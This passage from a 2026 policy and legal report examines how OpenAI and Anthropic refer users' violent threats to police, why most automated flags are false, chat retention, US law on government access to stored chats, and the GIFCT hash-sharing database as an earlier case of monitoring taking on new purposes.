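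The October announcement also introduced measures short of calling the police. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reported that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat if someone seemed to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI might pause an account after several such chats. Since July, the company has notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. A parent can often find out quickly whether a child was writing a horror story. New limits on detail about past mass attacks apply to everyone, including historians. These measures will inconvenience harmless people too, but wrongly pausing an account does far less damage than wrongly sending the police.

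### Anthropic's referrals

Most public information about Anthropic's referrals comes from police records and local reporters. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) summarizes a review of police records by another news outlet, the San Francisco Standard, which found that Anthropic had reported threats against its staff or offices to the city's police at least nine times in 2026. Five of those threats came from conversations with Claude or its customer support chat.

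Two other cases began with Claude and reached police elsewhere. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an arrest in Lee County, Florida. *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*, by the Korean journalist 김 (2026), describes a police visit to a flat near Seoul. The table shows the five cases with the most detail.

| Month in 2026 | What the user wrote | What Anthropic's staff told police about the danger | Outcome |
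|---|---|---|---|
| June | From Oklahoma, angry about a refund: would come to the office with a pistol | Credible, given a criminal history involving violence | The man still uses Claude |
| July | Would bomb the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon | Not credible | Unclear whether police arrested anyone |
| August | Had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights" | The employee was not worried for his own safety | Ban; no arrest by early September |
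| September | Would "shoot up" a Florida sheriff's office, then mentioned a new gun | Unknown | Arrest and felony charge |
| November | From South Korea: would blow up the headquarters | Unknown | Police found no explosives and closed the case |

In four of the five cases, the threat was against Anthropic. Any business would report a bomb threat against its office, and the danger to AI companies is real. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) mentions that a few days after the August messages, guards in Anthropic's lobby stopped a man who said that an executive would be killed. Even the man from Oklahoma told the Standard that Anthropic had done what it was supposed to do.

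But a company that reports a threat against itself is the possible victim, the investigator and the holder of the evidence. In the Oklahoma case, an Anthropic security employee ran a background check on a customer who had spent more than $1,000 on a product and lost his temper over its glitches. The employee considered the threat credible but noted that Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. A shop might well do the same after a threatening phone call, but Anthropic has the customer's billing address and the full text of what he wrote to a machine.

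The timing is also a problem. The August user, who later said he had been joking, wrote on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic called the police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday. That was far too slow if its staff believed that a man with a rifle was about to shoot the chief executive. The employee who spoke to the police said the company takes threats seriously and wanted the incident documented. Documentation may help officers recognise an escalating pattern, but it is a much weaker reason for handing over a customer's identity than stopping an imminent attack.

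In the November case, the user, annoyed by one of Claude's answers, wrote that he would ship explosives to the headquarters as freight. Anthropic passed his message and details to the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. Officers traced him and arrived at his home eight days after he wrote the message, with a special operations unit on standby. He told them he had been swearing in anger as a joke.

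The information police receive also varies. Anthropic supplied identifying details in all five of the San Francisco chat cases, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and billing addresses. A police report on the July threat quotes the user's words at length. In August, however, Anthropic would not show officers the messages and cited an internal policy, according to Boguslaw, an investigative reporter who wrote about the company's security operation for the Prospect. This is an odd way to protect privacy, because the police got a suspect's name without the messages they needed to judge for themselves whether to suspect him.

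The Florida case went furthest. A 30-year-old woman told Claude before dawn on a Saturday that she would shoot up the sheriff's office, and wrote the following night that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, and a human team reviewed and reported them. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. The charge, filed on 30 September, falls under a Florida law on written threats of mass shootings, which covers threats that another person may view. She later told investigators that she uses AI like a diary. If so, Anthropic's reviewers were the only people likely to read her messages, and the monitoring may have made the threat a crime by showing it to them. That doesn't make the report unreasonable, since a named target and a new gun are about as specific as such warnings get, and the reviewers could not have known that she thought of Claude as a diary.

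Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". This standard is broader than OpenAI's because it covers property and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. The policy permits sharing but doesn't require it. Brinsa objects that Anthropic explains in its policies what it may do, but not who decides, how quickly, by what threshold, or what happens to the flagged conversations that nobody reports.

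On 23 November 2026, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published a paper in which Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno examined what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta tell the public about how they handle violent content. Brinsa drew on their work to argue that outsiders can't see the gap between a company's written policy and what its staff do when a flag comes in.

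The referrals may also supply information to a wider security operation. Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that it follows worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", and that it was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to the police. Boguslaw found an Anthropic job advertisement for an intelligence specialist whose duties include tracking threats such as terrorism, crime and activism. He regards this as a system for watching critics of AI. His article doesn't show that Anthropic searches Claude conversations for activists, and the reported chats all contained explicit threats. However, the staff who reported users in San Francisco worked in the company's security operation, so the same department handles flagged chats and watches for protests. A rule on which conversations may enter the person-of-interest files would address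 much of Boguslaw's concern.

### Why most flags are false

Even an excellent filter will mostly flag harmless people when it searches for something very rare. The numbers in the following example are invented, except for the size of the user base, which is about the number of weekly ChatGPT users in autumn 2026.

Suppose 1.2 billion people use a chatbot and one in a million of them, or 1,200 people, is planning violence. Suppose also that the automated filter catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 1,188 people who are planning violence and about 1.2 million who are not, so roughly one in a thousand flagged users is planning violence.

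To reduce about 1.2 million flags to 200 referrals, reviewers would have to discard about 99.98% of them. Even if all 200 people referred were real planners, reviewers would still have left out 1,000 other planners. Reading every flag, at five minutes each, would take 100,000 hours, or about 190 people working full time for three months. OpenAI has described its reviewers as a small team, so software must either produce far fewer flags or discard most of them before a person reads them.

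Even if a better filter wrongly flagged one harmless user in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, it would still produce 12,000 false flags, about ten for every true one.

After June 2025, OpenAI changed the rule that reviewers apply once they have read a conversation. The next table compares a strict rule with a looser one, keeping the original filter. Under the strict rule, reviewers refer one in 10 of the real planners they see and one in 15,000 of the harmless users. Under the looser rule, they refer half of the planners and one in 1,000 of the harmless users.

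| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real planners referred | 119 | 594 |
| Harmless users referred | 80 | 1,200 |
| Total referrals | 199 | 1,794 |
| Share of referrals that are wrong | 40% | 67% |

The looser rule finds five times as many people planning a killing, but it also sends the police after fifteen times as many harmless people. For each additional planner it finds, it refers between two and three more harmless people. Almost anyone would accept that to prevent a killing if a referral meant a polite phone call, but the choice is much less obvious if it means an armed raid or weeks in a cell. Whether the looser rule is worth using also depends on how many of the planners would have carried out their plans and how many of those the police would have stopped.

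Loosening the automated filter is a worse tradeoff. A filter that caught every planner but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would find 12 more planners and produce nearly 11 million more false flags. Reviewers would have less time for each flag and would probably make more mistakes, both clearing planners and confirming false flags.

Nobody outside the companies can replace these invented numbers with real ones. If OpenAI published how many flags its reviewers read and how many referrals turned out to be justified, outsiders could tell whether its situation is closer to the left column or the right. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the filter did flag the account, but the reviewers who read it decided against a referral.

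### The argument over a duty to warn

The idea that someone who learns of a planned killing should have to act is most familiar from psychotherapy. In the Tarasoff case of 1976, the Supreme Court of California ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to another person must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by giving a warning. The psychologist in the case had alerted the campus police, who briefly held the patient and then released him. About two months later, he killed Tatiana Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned.

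Supporters of a similar duty for AI companies can point out that a future attacker may have revealed the plan only to a chatbot. Company staff have already read the conversation by the time they consider a referral, so keeping quiet protects only what remains of the user's privacy. A ban does little to protect the potential victims, as the second Tumbler Ridge account showed. And if reporting is optional, a company can weigh a stranger's life against bad publicity about spying on its customers. AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal article about OpenAI employees who had warned internally that the company was failing to report violent users. Employees like these would have more influence if the law required reporting.

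Yet a therapist's position differs from a company's. A therapist knows the patient, can ask what a remark meant, and usually explains the limits of confidentiality at the start. A reviewer at OpenAI reads text from a stranger, one of more than a billion users, and cannot ask what it meant without revealing the investigation. The therapist also sees perhaps a few dozen patients, too few to produce the many false alarms in the illustration.

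A legal duty to report threats would probably lead companies to send police even more reports. If victims' families could sue a company for missing a killer, but harmless users could not easily sue it for a mistaken report, the company would have a strong incentive to report whenever it was in doubt. Anthropic already reports some threats that its own staff don't believe, without any such duty. Police would then have to sort through the reports with even less context than the company had, and could miss a real warning among them.

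Mistakes are most likely to affect people who are mentally ill or in distress. When the user in the July case announced the bomb, Claude replied with a suicide helpline and an emergency number. The user later told the Standard that AI does terrible damage to people with "neurodivergent profiles". OpenAI does not refer self-harm cases to the police because it wants to respect users' privacy, but a person in crisis may talk about suicide and killing somebody in the same conversation. If people in crisis come to expect that they will be reported to the police, some will stop confiding in the chatbot, which might otherwise have directed them to help.

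Mental illness isn't always a reason against reporting a user, though. Futurism describes a man who called the chatbot his "best friend" and believed that his elderly mother was trying to poison him. He killed her and then himself. Someone with that delusion may never write anything that sounds like a threat, so a company would report him only if its rule didn't require one. Under such a rule, it would also report many frightened people who will never hurt anyone.

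Fiction causes a similar problem. A crime writer may spend weeks discussing with ChatGPT how a character plans a shooting without ever mentioning that the character is invented. People who use chatbots for role-play often stay in character on purpose. Reviewers can usually tell that it is fiction if they can see months of the same story, but they may not if they see only the flagged exchange. A police officer who receives only the user's messages from that exchange is also likely to miss it.

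The police visit itself can be dangerous. The Korean police found an embarrassed man and left, and the Florida deputies made their arrest peacefully. But officers responding to a reported threat to shoot people expect a gunman. In a country where many households own guns, a frightened or delusional person who comes to the door armed could easily die. The company that made the report may never find out how the visit ended, so it may never learn that its judgement was wrong.

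It seems defensible to require companies to report specific and serious threats against people they can identify, after a human reviewer has read the threats in context. This narrow duty would cover the Florida messages and probably the Brazilian ones. It might not have covered Tumbler Ridge, the case that did most to create demand for a duty to warn, because reviewers saw no credible and imminent plan. Only a broad duty would have been sure to cover that case, and a broad duty would send the police to the homes of many more harmless people.

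That makes other responses worth developing. In April OpenAI announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom the company could notify if the user seemed to need support. A sister or an old friend knows things about the user that a reviewer or police officer doesn't. This would not help with users who name nobody, and it could be dangerous if the contact were the intended victim. But for the many cases between a dark joke and a planned murder, it is better than having to choose between banning users and reporting them to the FBI.

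### Where mandatory reporting stands

AI Law Wiki noted in May 2026 that AI companies in the United States have no clear legal obligation to report a user who discloses planned violence. It suggested that the Wall Street Journal's article might increase interest in Congress, where proposals on AI safety reporting already existed. OpenAI and Anthropic have made their known referrals voluntarily, under policies they wrote and can change.

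Canada's government introduced a broader online safety bill, C-34, in June 2026. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* tested four popular chatbots against seven kinds of harm covered by the bill, and in roughly one in three attempts a chatbot produced harmful content or helped with it. Those tests concern what a chatbot will do for its user, which is a separate matter from whether the company must report that user. OpenAI's promises to Canada about referrals, made in O'Leary's letter, are voluntary and carry no penalty.

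US law on child sexual abuse material offers legislators one model for a reporting duty. Online services must report such material when they become aware of it, but federal law does not require them to search for it. Applying the same rule to violence would give an advantage to companies that don't look, because they would have nothing to report, while a company that reads flagged conversations would take on a duty each time it found something. Requiring every company to search would remove that advantage, but the government would then be ordering the monitoring of more than a billion people's conversations, most of them harmless.

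## Court orders and government demands for stored chats

An AI company chooses what to send when it refers a user to the police, but not when it receives a legal demand. A legal demand is a subpoena, court order or warrant that requires the company to hand over records, and it may come from a detective or from the other side in a lawsuit. It can cover records the company kept for an unrelated purpose. If OpenAI stores a conversation for 30 days to look for weapons misuse, a fraud investigator can ask for it during that time.

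In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, the Stanford legal scholar Pfefferkorn (2025) wrote of user data, "if you keep it, they will come". Legal demands also can't reach data that a company doesn't keep. For example, a 2025 court order requiring OpenAI to preserve its users' chats did not affect business customers whose chats OpenAI never stored.

### How long the companies keep chats

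| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| Flagged chat | No fixed period | Up to 2 years |
| Classifier scores | 30 days by default for API customers | Up to 7 years if the chat was flagged |
| Business traffic under a zero-retention agreement | Not kept, with exceptions | Not kept, except for 30 days on the most capable models |

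OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* allows the company to keep a deleted chat for longer than 30 days if "security or legal obligations" require it. In *Data retention policy in chatgpt*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, Sunny12 asked how long flagged prompts might be kept and was told that the policy sets no fixed period. Temporary chats don't appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

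Anthropic gives more precise retention periods, and they are long. According to its *How long do you store my data?*, the company may also keep chats for up to five years, without identifying details, if the user lets it train on them. It can keep scores for up to seven years, so a record that Claude's filters classed somebody as dangerous can outlast the conversation by five years. During those five years, nobody could check the text to see whether the flag was a mistake.

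It is also unclear how easily the police could get such a score. US law protects the content of a message better than the records around it, and a score could arguably be either. OpenAI's developer documentation calls classifier outputs "metadata derived from that customer content", which suggests they are records. But the legal definition of content includes information about a message's "substance, purport, or meaning", and a score for violent threats is that kind of information. OpenAI's policy on government requests doesn't mention scores.

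OpenAI keeps no prompts or answers in its logs from business customers it approves for zero data retention, except images that a scan flags as possible child sexual abuse material. It can withdraw this arrangement for a particular customer and model, with written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. A company can detect this only by comparing requests. When customers use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, their data is stored there, so investigators may also approach Amazon or Google.

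OpenAI is trying to do the same comparison without holding readable chats. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which the customer keeps the content on its own servers, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys only the customer has. Automated systems look for patterns across requests and report only the type and severity of the risk to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's rule. If OpenAI's system works as described, a government that wanted the conversations would have to go to the customer. Consumers, who make up most of ChatGPT's users, don't get this option.

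### Four ways for the government to get a chat

The main US law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Section 2703 sets out how the government can compel a provider to hand over a customer's data, and section 2702 limits what the provider may disclose voluntarily.

| Route | Who decides | What the government can get |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, agency or grand jury, usually without a judge | Basic account details: name, address, login times, internet addresses, means of payment |
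| Court order under section 2703(d) | A judge, if specific facts show that the records are probably relevant to a criminal investigation | Other records about the account, but not what the user wrote |
| Search warrant | A judge, if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | Prompts, answers and files |
| Emergency disclosure under section 2702 | The company | Anything needed to deal with a danger of death or serious injury |

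The Act's text lets officials get some stored content with less than a warrant. But in 2010 a federal appeals court held in United States v. Warshak that the Constitution requires a warrant for stored emails, and technology companies have generally insisted on a warrant for content since.

OpenAI's policy, which took effect on 1 January (OpenAI, 2026), follows this pattern. US officials need at least a subpoena for account details and a warrant for content. They must identify the account unambiguously and specify the period they want data from. While they prepare the paperwork, they can ask OpenAI to preserve the data for 90 days, and then for 90 more. OpenAI notifies the user before disclosing any data, unless the law forbids notice or the case is exceptional, such as an emergency. Requests for data on users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland must be made under Irish law.

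In an emergency, officials must explain why they have no time to get legal process, and OpenAI decides whether to help. The same section of the Act would also apply if a company reported a user without being asked.

Private litigants can't use these routes. The Act has no exception that lets a provider disclose a customer's messages in response to a civil subpoena, so lawyers usually get chats from the user instead. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* describes a teenager who sued four social media companies over harm to his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a message asking what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. Police also find chats by searching a suspect's phone. An AI company's retention limits don't matter in these cases if the conversation is still in the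 user's account.

### Does the Act cover chatbots?

Congress wrote the Act for services that carry messages between people and services that store or process data for customers. Prompts do not fit neatly into the first category because they go to the company's own machine rather than to another person.

Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argued that the Act fits these models well enough. For over 20 years, courts have treated traffic between a person's browser and a website as electronic communication, although no human is at the other end. Federal agents also cited the Act when they sought a warrant for ChatGPT data in 2025, though she conceded that they may have reused a template. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a panel at a 2026 privacy conference also thought the Act probably covered many chatbots,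 but accepted that a court could disagree because the Act's definitions are outdated.

Safety monitoring gives opponents an argument that the Act doesn't protect stored chats. The Act protects data held by a storage or processing service only if the provider isn't authorised to read it to provide some other service. An AI company that reads chats to train its models, or perhaps to enforce its rules, arguably fails this condition. The condition doesn't apply to services that carry messages, so protection may depend on which of these two categories, defined in 1986, a judge thinks Claude belongs to.

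The dispute has so far mattered little for warrants, because OpenAI demands one whether or not the Act applies, but it matters much more for voluntary reports. If the Act applies, a company may volunteer a user's messages to the police only under an exception, such as an emergency or the protection of its own rights or property. Some of the threats that Anthropic reported in San Francisco would not count as emergencies, because its staff didn't find them credible, though the exception for the company's rights or property might cover them. If the Act doesn't apply, it doesn't limit what an AI company may volunteer.

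The Constitution might protect users even where the Act doesn't. But under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in 1976 but has since narrowed it. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the court protected the location history that phone companies collect. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains that Chatrie v. United States (29 June 2026) extended that protection to location data that police obtain with a geofence warrant, which is a warrant for a company's records of who was near a given place at a given time.

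Best Lawyers noted that the reasoning in Chatrie applies to chats but the holding does not, because a chat log isn't location data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), no federal court appeared to have ruled on chat histories by May. EFF, a digital rights group, maintains that the Constitution already requires a warrant for them, as it does for letters and emails. The courts will probably agree, since a year of somebody's conversations with ChatGPT can reveal more than a year of their movements. Until they do, users depend heavily on company policy, which varies by company. Pfefferkorn pointed out that xAI's policy lists a subpoena as one kind of legal process that may be enough, and doesn't say that content requires a warrant.

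### How often governments ask

OpenAI still gets few requests for its size, but the number is growing fast.

| Period | Requests for account details | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Requests for content grew elevenfold between the first and last of these periods. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content in 62 of 75 cases, covering 84 accounts. It granted only one in ten emergency requests. These figures exclude national security demands, which US law lets companies report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for that half-year was 0 to 249.

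Anthropic reported no requests for the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two requests for content, covering eight accounts, and complied with both. It also received 20 requests for account details and provided data in seven cases. The report for the second half was still its newest when the company updated its transparency page in July 2026.

OpenAI made 200-odd referrals in the third quarter of 2026, more than all the requests for content it received in the previous six months. For violent threats, at least, police may now see conversations more often because of OpenAI's own monitoring than because of a warrant. The two overlap, because officers who receive a referral may then get a warrant for the rest of the account.

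### Finding a person from a prompt

*DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data* (Brewster, 2025) revealed the first known federal search warrant for ChatGPT user data, which a court in Maine had just unsealed.

Agents from Homeland Security Investigations had spent about a year trying to identify the person who ran a group of child abuse sites. While chatting online with an undercover agent, the suspect mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of the results. In one prompt, the suspect had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The prompt was unrelated to the crime, but probably nobody else had received the same answer. A warrant required OpenAI to find the account used to enter the prompt around 18 April 2025 and to supply the user's names, login records, internet addresses and other details for that month. OpenAI sent a spreadsheet, and the authorities arrested a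 suspect.

Pfefferkorn considered this warrant properly narrow because it concerned one person, against whom the agents already had ample evidence, but the method worried her. With an ordinary warrant, agents start with a suspect and seek that person's records, whereas here they started with some text and sought to learn whose it was. A broader warrant of this kind might demand the name of everyone who had asked ChatGPT about an address before a fire there, which could include party guests and a delivery driver as well as the arsonist.

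Google's experience suggests that such demands can multiply quickly. After the company began complying with geofence warrants, they grew to over a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. OpenAI requires that a request unambiguously identify the account, which would exclude the broadest demands if the company enforces the rule and judges accept it. AI companies may find it hard to argue that they can't search conversations by topic, because Anthropic's Clio already groups them that way and, in safety investigations, traces them back to accounts.

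### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

The largest disclosure so far involved users who were not suspected of any wrongdoing. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training its models on their work, and they wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced it. In 2025 they persuaded a court to order OpenAI to preserve its users' chats indefinitely, including deleted ones. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the free and ordinary paid versions of ChatGPT and API customers without a zero-retention agreement, but exempted OpenAI's large business and education plans.

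OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In October it still held some data from April to September of that year, in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. If a user deleted a conversation in May 2025 and expected it to be gone by June, OpenAI may have kept it for months or longer after that.

The publishers also demanded a random sample of 20 million older conversations, dating from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI wanted to hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works, according to the National Law Review (2026). A magistrate judge ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reported that District Judge Sidney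 Stein upheld her decision on 5 January, finding she had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against the relevance of the chats. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs, from before it had installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reciting protected text.

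The publishers had a fair reason to want a random sample, since one chosen by the defendant might hide how common copying was. But even with names removed, chats still contain what people type about their illnesses, employers and marriages. The users were not parties to the case, and the company arguing for their privacy also had a strong interest in keeping the evidence from its opponents.

### The Tumbler Ridge logs

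OpenAI's interests and its users' privacy are even harder to separate in the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia are suing the company in California, and OpenAI asked the court to keep the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT sealed.

District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal all of the logs on 3 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, reported that she found OpenAI and its chief executive had not given specific, compelling reasons for secrecy, and that sealing everything was particularly inappropriate because the press had already reported many of the messages. She also rejected an argument based on the Stored Communications Act. She ordered OpenAI to release the logs on 8 December. Tactical advice, instructions for making weapons or explosives,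 and some identifying details will stay hidden, as the plaintiffs had requested.

The best argument for letting courts open stored chats is that they can preserve evidence of a company's own mistakes, although keeping them also exposes users to demands from strangers. Outsiders have had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the staff who read the account in June 2025 saw no credible and imminent plan. The logs should let them judge that for themselves. If OpenAI had deleted everything when it closed the account, the families would have had much less evidence about what it knew.

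In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a separate proposed class action, a case brought on behalf of everyone in the same position. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* summarises their claim that OpenAI misled users about privacy, because people at outside companies review millions of conversations without the users' consent. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, they could also affect the constitutional question. The panel that Perkins Coie summarised warned that a user's claim to privacy may weaken as more companies gain access to the data.

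### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government but does not bind private companies. OpenAI can scan every chat without a warrant because it does so by its own choice, and the police may then look at what it found. The Supreme Court confirmed this in United States v. Jacobsen (1984), after employees of a courier firm opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. But if officers search significantly further than the private party did, they generally need a warrant. This rule is called the private-search doctrine, and two cases about child abuse images show how searches that rely on an automated system can violate it.

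In United States v. Ackerman (2016), AOL's software found that one of four images attached to an email matched the hash of a known abuse image. AOL sent the email, unopened, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. An analyst opened it and looked at all four attachments. A federal appeals court held that the centre was part of the government, or at least acting for it, because of the powers and duties Congress had given it. The analyst had therefore carried out a government search that went beyond AOL's. A later ruling upheld the conviction, finding that the people involved had acted in good faith.

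Google's software used hashes to match four of Luke Wilson's email attachments to images that its employees had seen before, and Google reported him without anyone there opening the files. A police officer then opened them without a warrant. In United States v. Wilson (2021), an appeals court ruled that the officer had learned more from looking than Google had from the match, and it overturned Wilson's conviction. Two other appeals courts had already reached the opposite conclusion in similar cases, reasoning that a hash match is so reliable that opening the file reveals almost nothing new.

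That reasoning would be much less help to prosecutors in a case about an AI classifier. A hash match identifies a file that somebody has already examined, whereas a classifier only estimates what something new contains, as does a filter for violent threats in text. Most of the 15,079 child abuse reports that Anthropic made in the first half of 2026 came from hash matches, but 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images nobody has catalogued.

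If a company forwards a flagged chat that none of its staff have read, the first officer to read it may be conducting a search that needs a warrant. Having a human reviewer read it first protects the prosecution as well as the user. If the reviewer read only one exchange but the company sends a year of conversations, Ackerman suggests that the police need a warrant for the rest. In an emergency, officers can usually act without one.

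All this assumes that the company searched by choice. If the government made it search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent, which would make even the first scan a government search. The main precedent is Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), which concerned federal rules that required some drug and alcohol tests of railway workers and permitted others. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to the optional tests, because the government had strongly encouraged them and wanted to share in the results.

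A law that ordered AI companies to scan every conversation for planned violence and report what they found would face this problem. The scans would take place without a judge's approval, and nearly all the people scanned would be under no suspicion. If a court recognised a right to privacy in chats, a defendant could ask it to exclude the conversation and any evidence the police had found because of it, which could make some killers harder to convict.

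The government could argue that chat monitoring is meant to prevent harm, since the court in Skinner allowed the tests because their purpose was to prevent accidents. That argument would be difficult to make if the law sent the results to the police, because the court has refused to extend the exception to programmes that mainly gather evidence of crime. Evidence that officers gathered in good faith under a new law could probably still be used if a court later struck the law down, but this would protect only the early prosecutions. The government could also argue that a warning can save someone's life even if the chat is never used at trial.

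Congress avoided the difficulty with child abuse material by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to search for it, and courts have relied on that distinction. In United States v. Richardson (2010), for example, a federal appeals court held that AOL was not a government agent when it scanned a customer's email. A duty to report threats of violence would be easier to defend in court if it also left searching optional.

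Even without a new law, official pressure can make it less clear whether a company is searching chats for itself or for the government. After the Commerce Department's order cut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic promised to tell officials quickly about significant patterns of misuse. A user prosecuted because of such a report could argue that Anthropic had been searching on the government's behalf. The argument would probably fail, because the company did the same kind of monitoring long before the order. It would be much stronger if officials began telling Anthropic what to look for.

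## What happened when earlier monitoring systems took on new purposes

Companies and governments extended monitoring systems to new purposes long before AI chatbots existed. Internet companies applied a technique for finding child abuse images to terrorist propaganda. Apple planned to run the same technique on its customers' phones, but dropped the idea after critics warned that it could be used to search for other things. The US Treasury used records of international bank transfers to look for terrorists, at first in secret and later with European overseers checking its searches.

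### From child abuse images to terrorist propaganda

A company that wants to keep child abuse images off its service needs something to compare uploads with, but possessing the images is a crime in many countries. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) explains how hash-matching gets round this problem. A few organisations, such as the US clearing house NCMEC, may legally keep the images. They give companies a list of the images' hashes, or digital fingerprints, to check uploads against.

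An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, captures the general look of a picture, so similar pictures get similar hashes. If each hash were a string of 256 ones and zeros, a resized copy of a known image might differ from the original in ten places, while an unrelated photograph would differ in about 128. The software counts the differences and reports a match if there are few enough. Allowing more differences catches more altered copies but also wrongly flags more innocent pictures.

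The software works the same way whatever the pictures show, so a company only needs a different list of fingerprints to look for something else. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, has run a shared list for terrorist material since 2017. When one member finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's fingerprint to the list, and the others can check whether anyone has uploaded the same video to their services. The companies share no user data, and each decides under its own rules what to do about a match.

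Terrorist material is harder to police by fingerprint matching than child abuse images are. Possessing an abuse image is a crime for almost everyone, whatever the reason. But a terrorist's video may also appear in a news report or an archive of war crimes, and its fingerprint is the same there as on a recruiter's page, so a person has to check how it is being used.

GIFCT's database at first accepted only images and videos produced by groups and people on the United Nations sanctions list. In 2019, the year a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, GIFCT added footage that attackers had made of their own violence. It later added attackers' manifestos, the branded publications of violent extremist groups, and links to eligible material. ASIS International's *Tech Counterterrorism Organization Expands Focus to Include Ethnonationalists, Domestic Extremists*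 reported that GIFCT's director wanted the database to cover far-right groups as well.

There was a good reason to change the rule. The UN list concentrates on Islamist groups, and white supremacist attackers rarely belong to any formal organisation. Under the original rule, the database would have covered a call to murder from Islamic State but missed a very similar one from a neo-Nazi.

GIFCT made the change fairly openly. GIFCT (2021) announced that it would consult outside experts, its members, its advisory committee and civil society groups, and GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) then set out the new rules. Material from an unlisted group qualifies under the new behavioural test only if it meets four conditions:

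- its producer is not a government body;
- it carries a recognisable mark of the group or ideology, such as a logo or slogan;
- hatred of people for a characteristic such as race or religion is central to the group's ideology;
- the material itself calls for violence.

*A Taxonomy for the Classification of Post-Organisational Violent Extremist & Terrorist Content* (Davey, Comerford and colleagues, 2021) proposed a broader scheme for GIFCT's database, with categories for non-violent material too. GIFCT kept its condition about violence for material from unlisted groups, but anything a UN-listed group produces is eligible, including a leaflet about food aid. The database's expansion only partly fits Koops's definition of function creep, because its scope grew in small steps but GIFCT described them publicly.

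The companies that use the database also control its rules. According to GIFCT (2026), Meta chairs a board of founding companies and others that the members elect, while outsiders only advise. The database held 408,000 items in 2024, up from about 320,000 when GIFCT announced the far-right expansion. Members can record that they disagree with a label or think an item doesn't meet the rules, but users whose posts match an entry have no part in that process. Outsiders can read the rules but can't easily check whether the entries follow them. According to VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, researchers at START, a terrorism research centre, recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, and GIFCT planned to adopt them during 2025.

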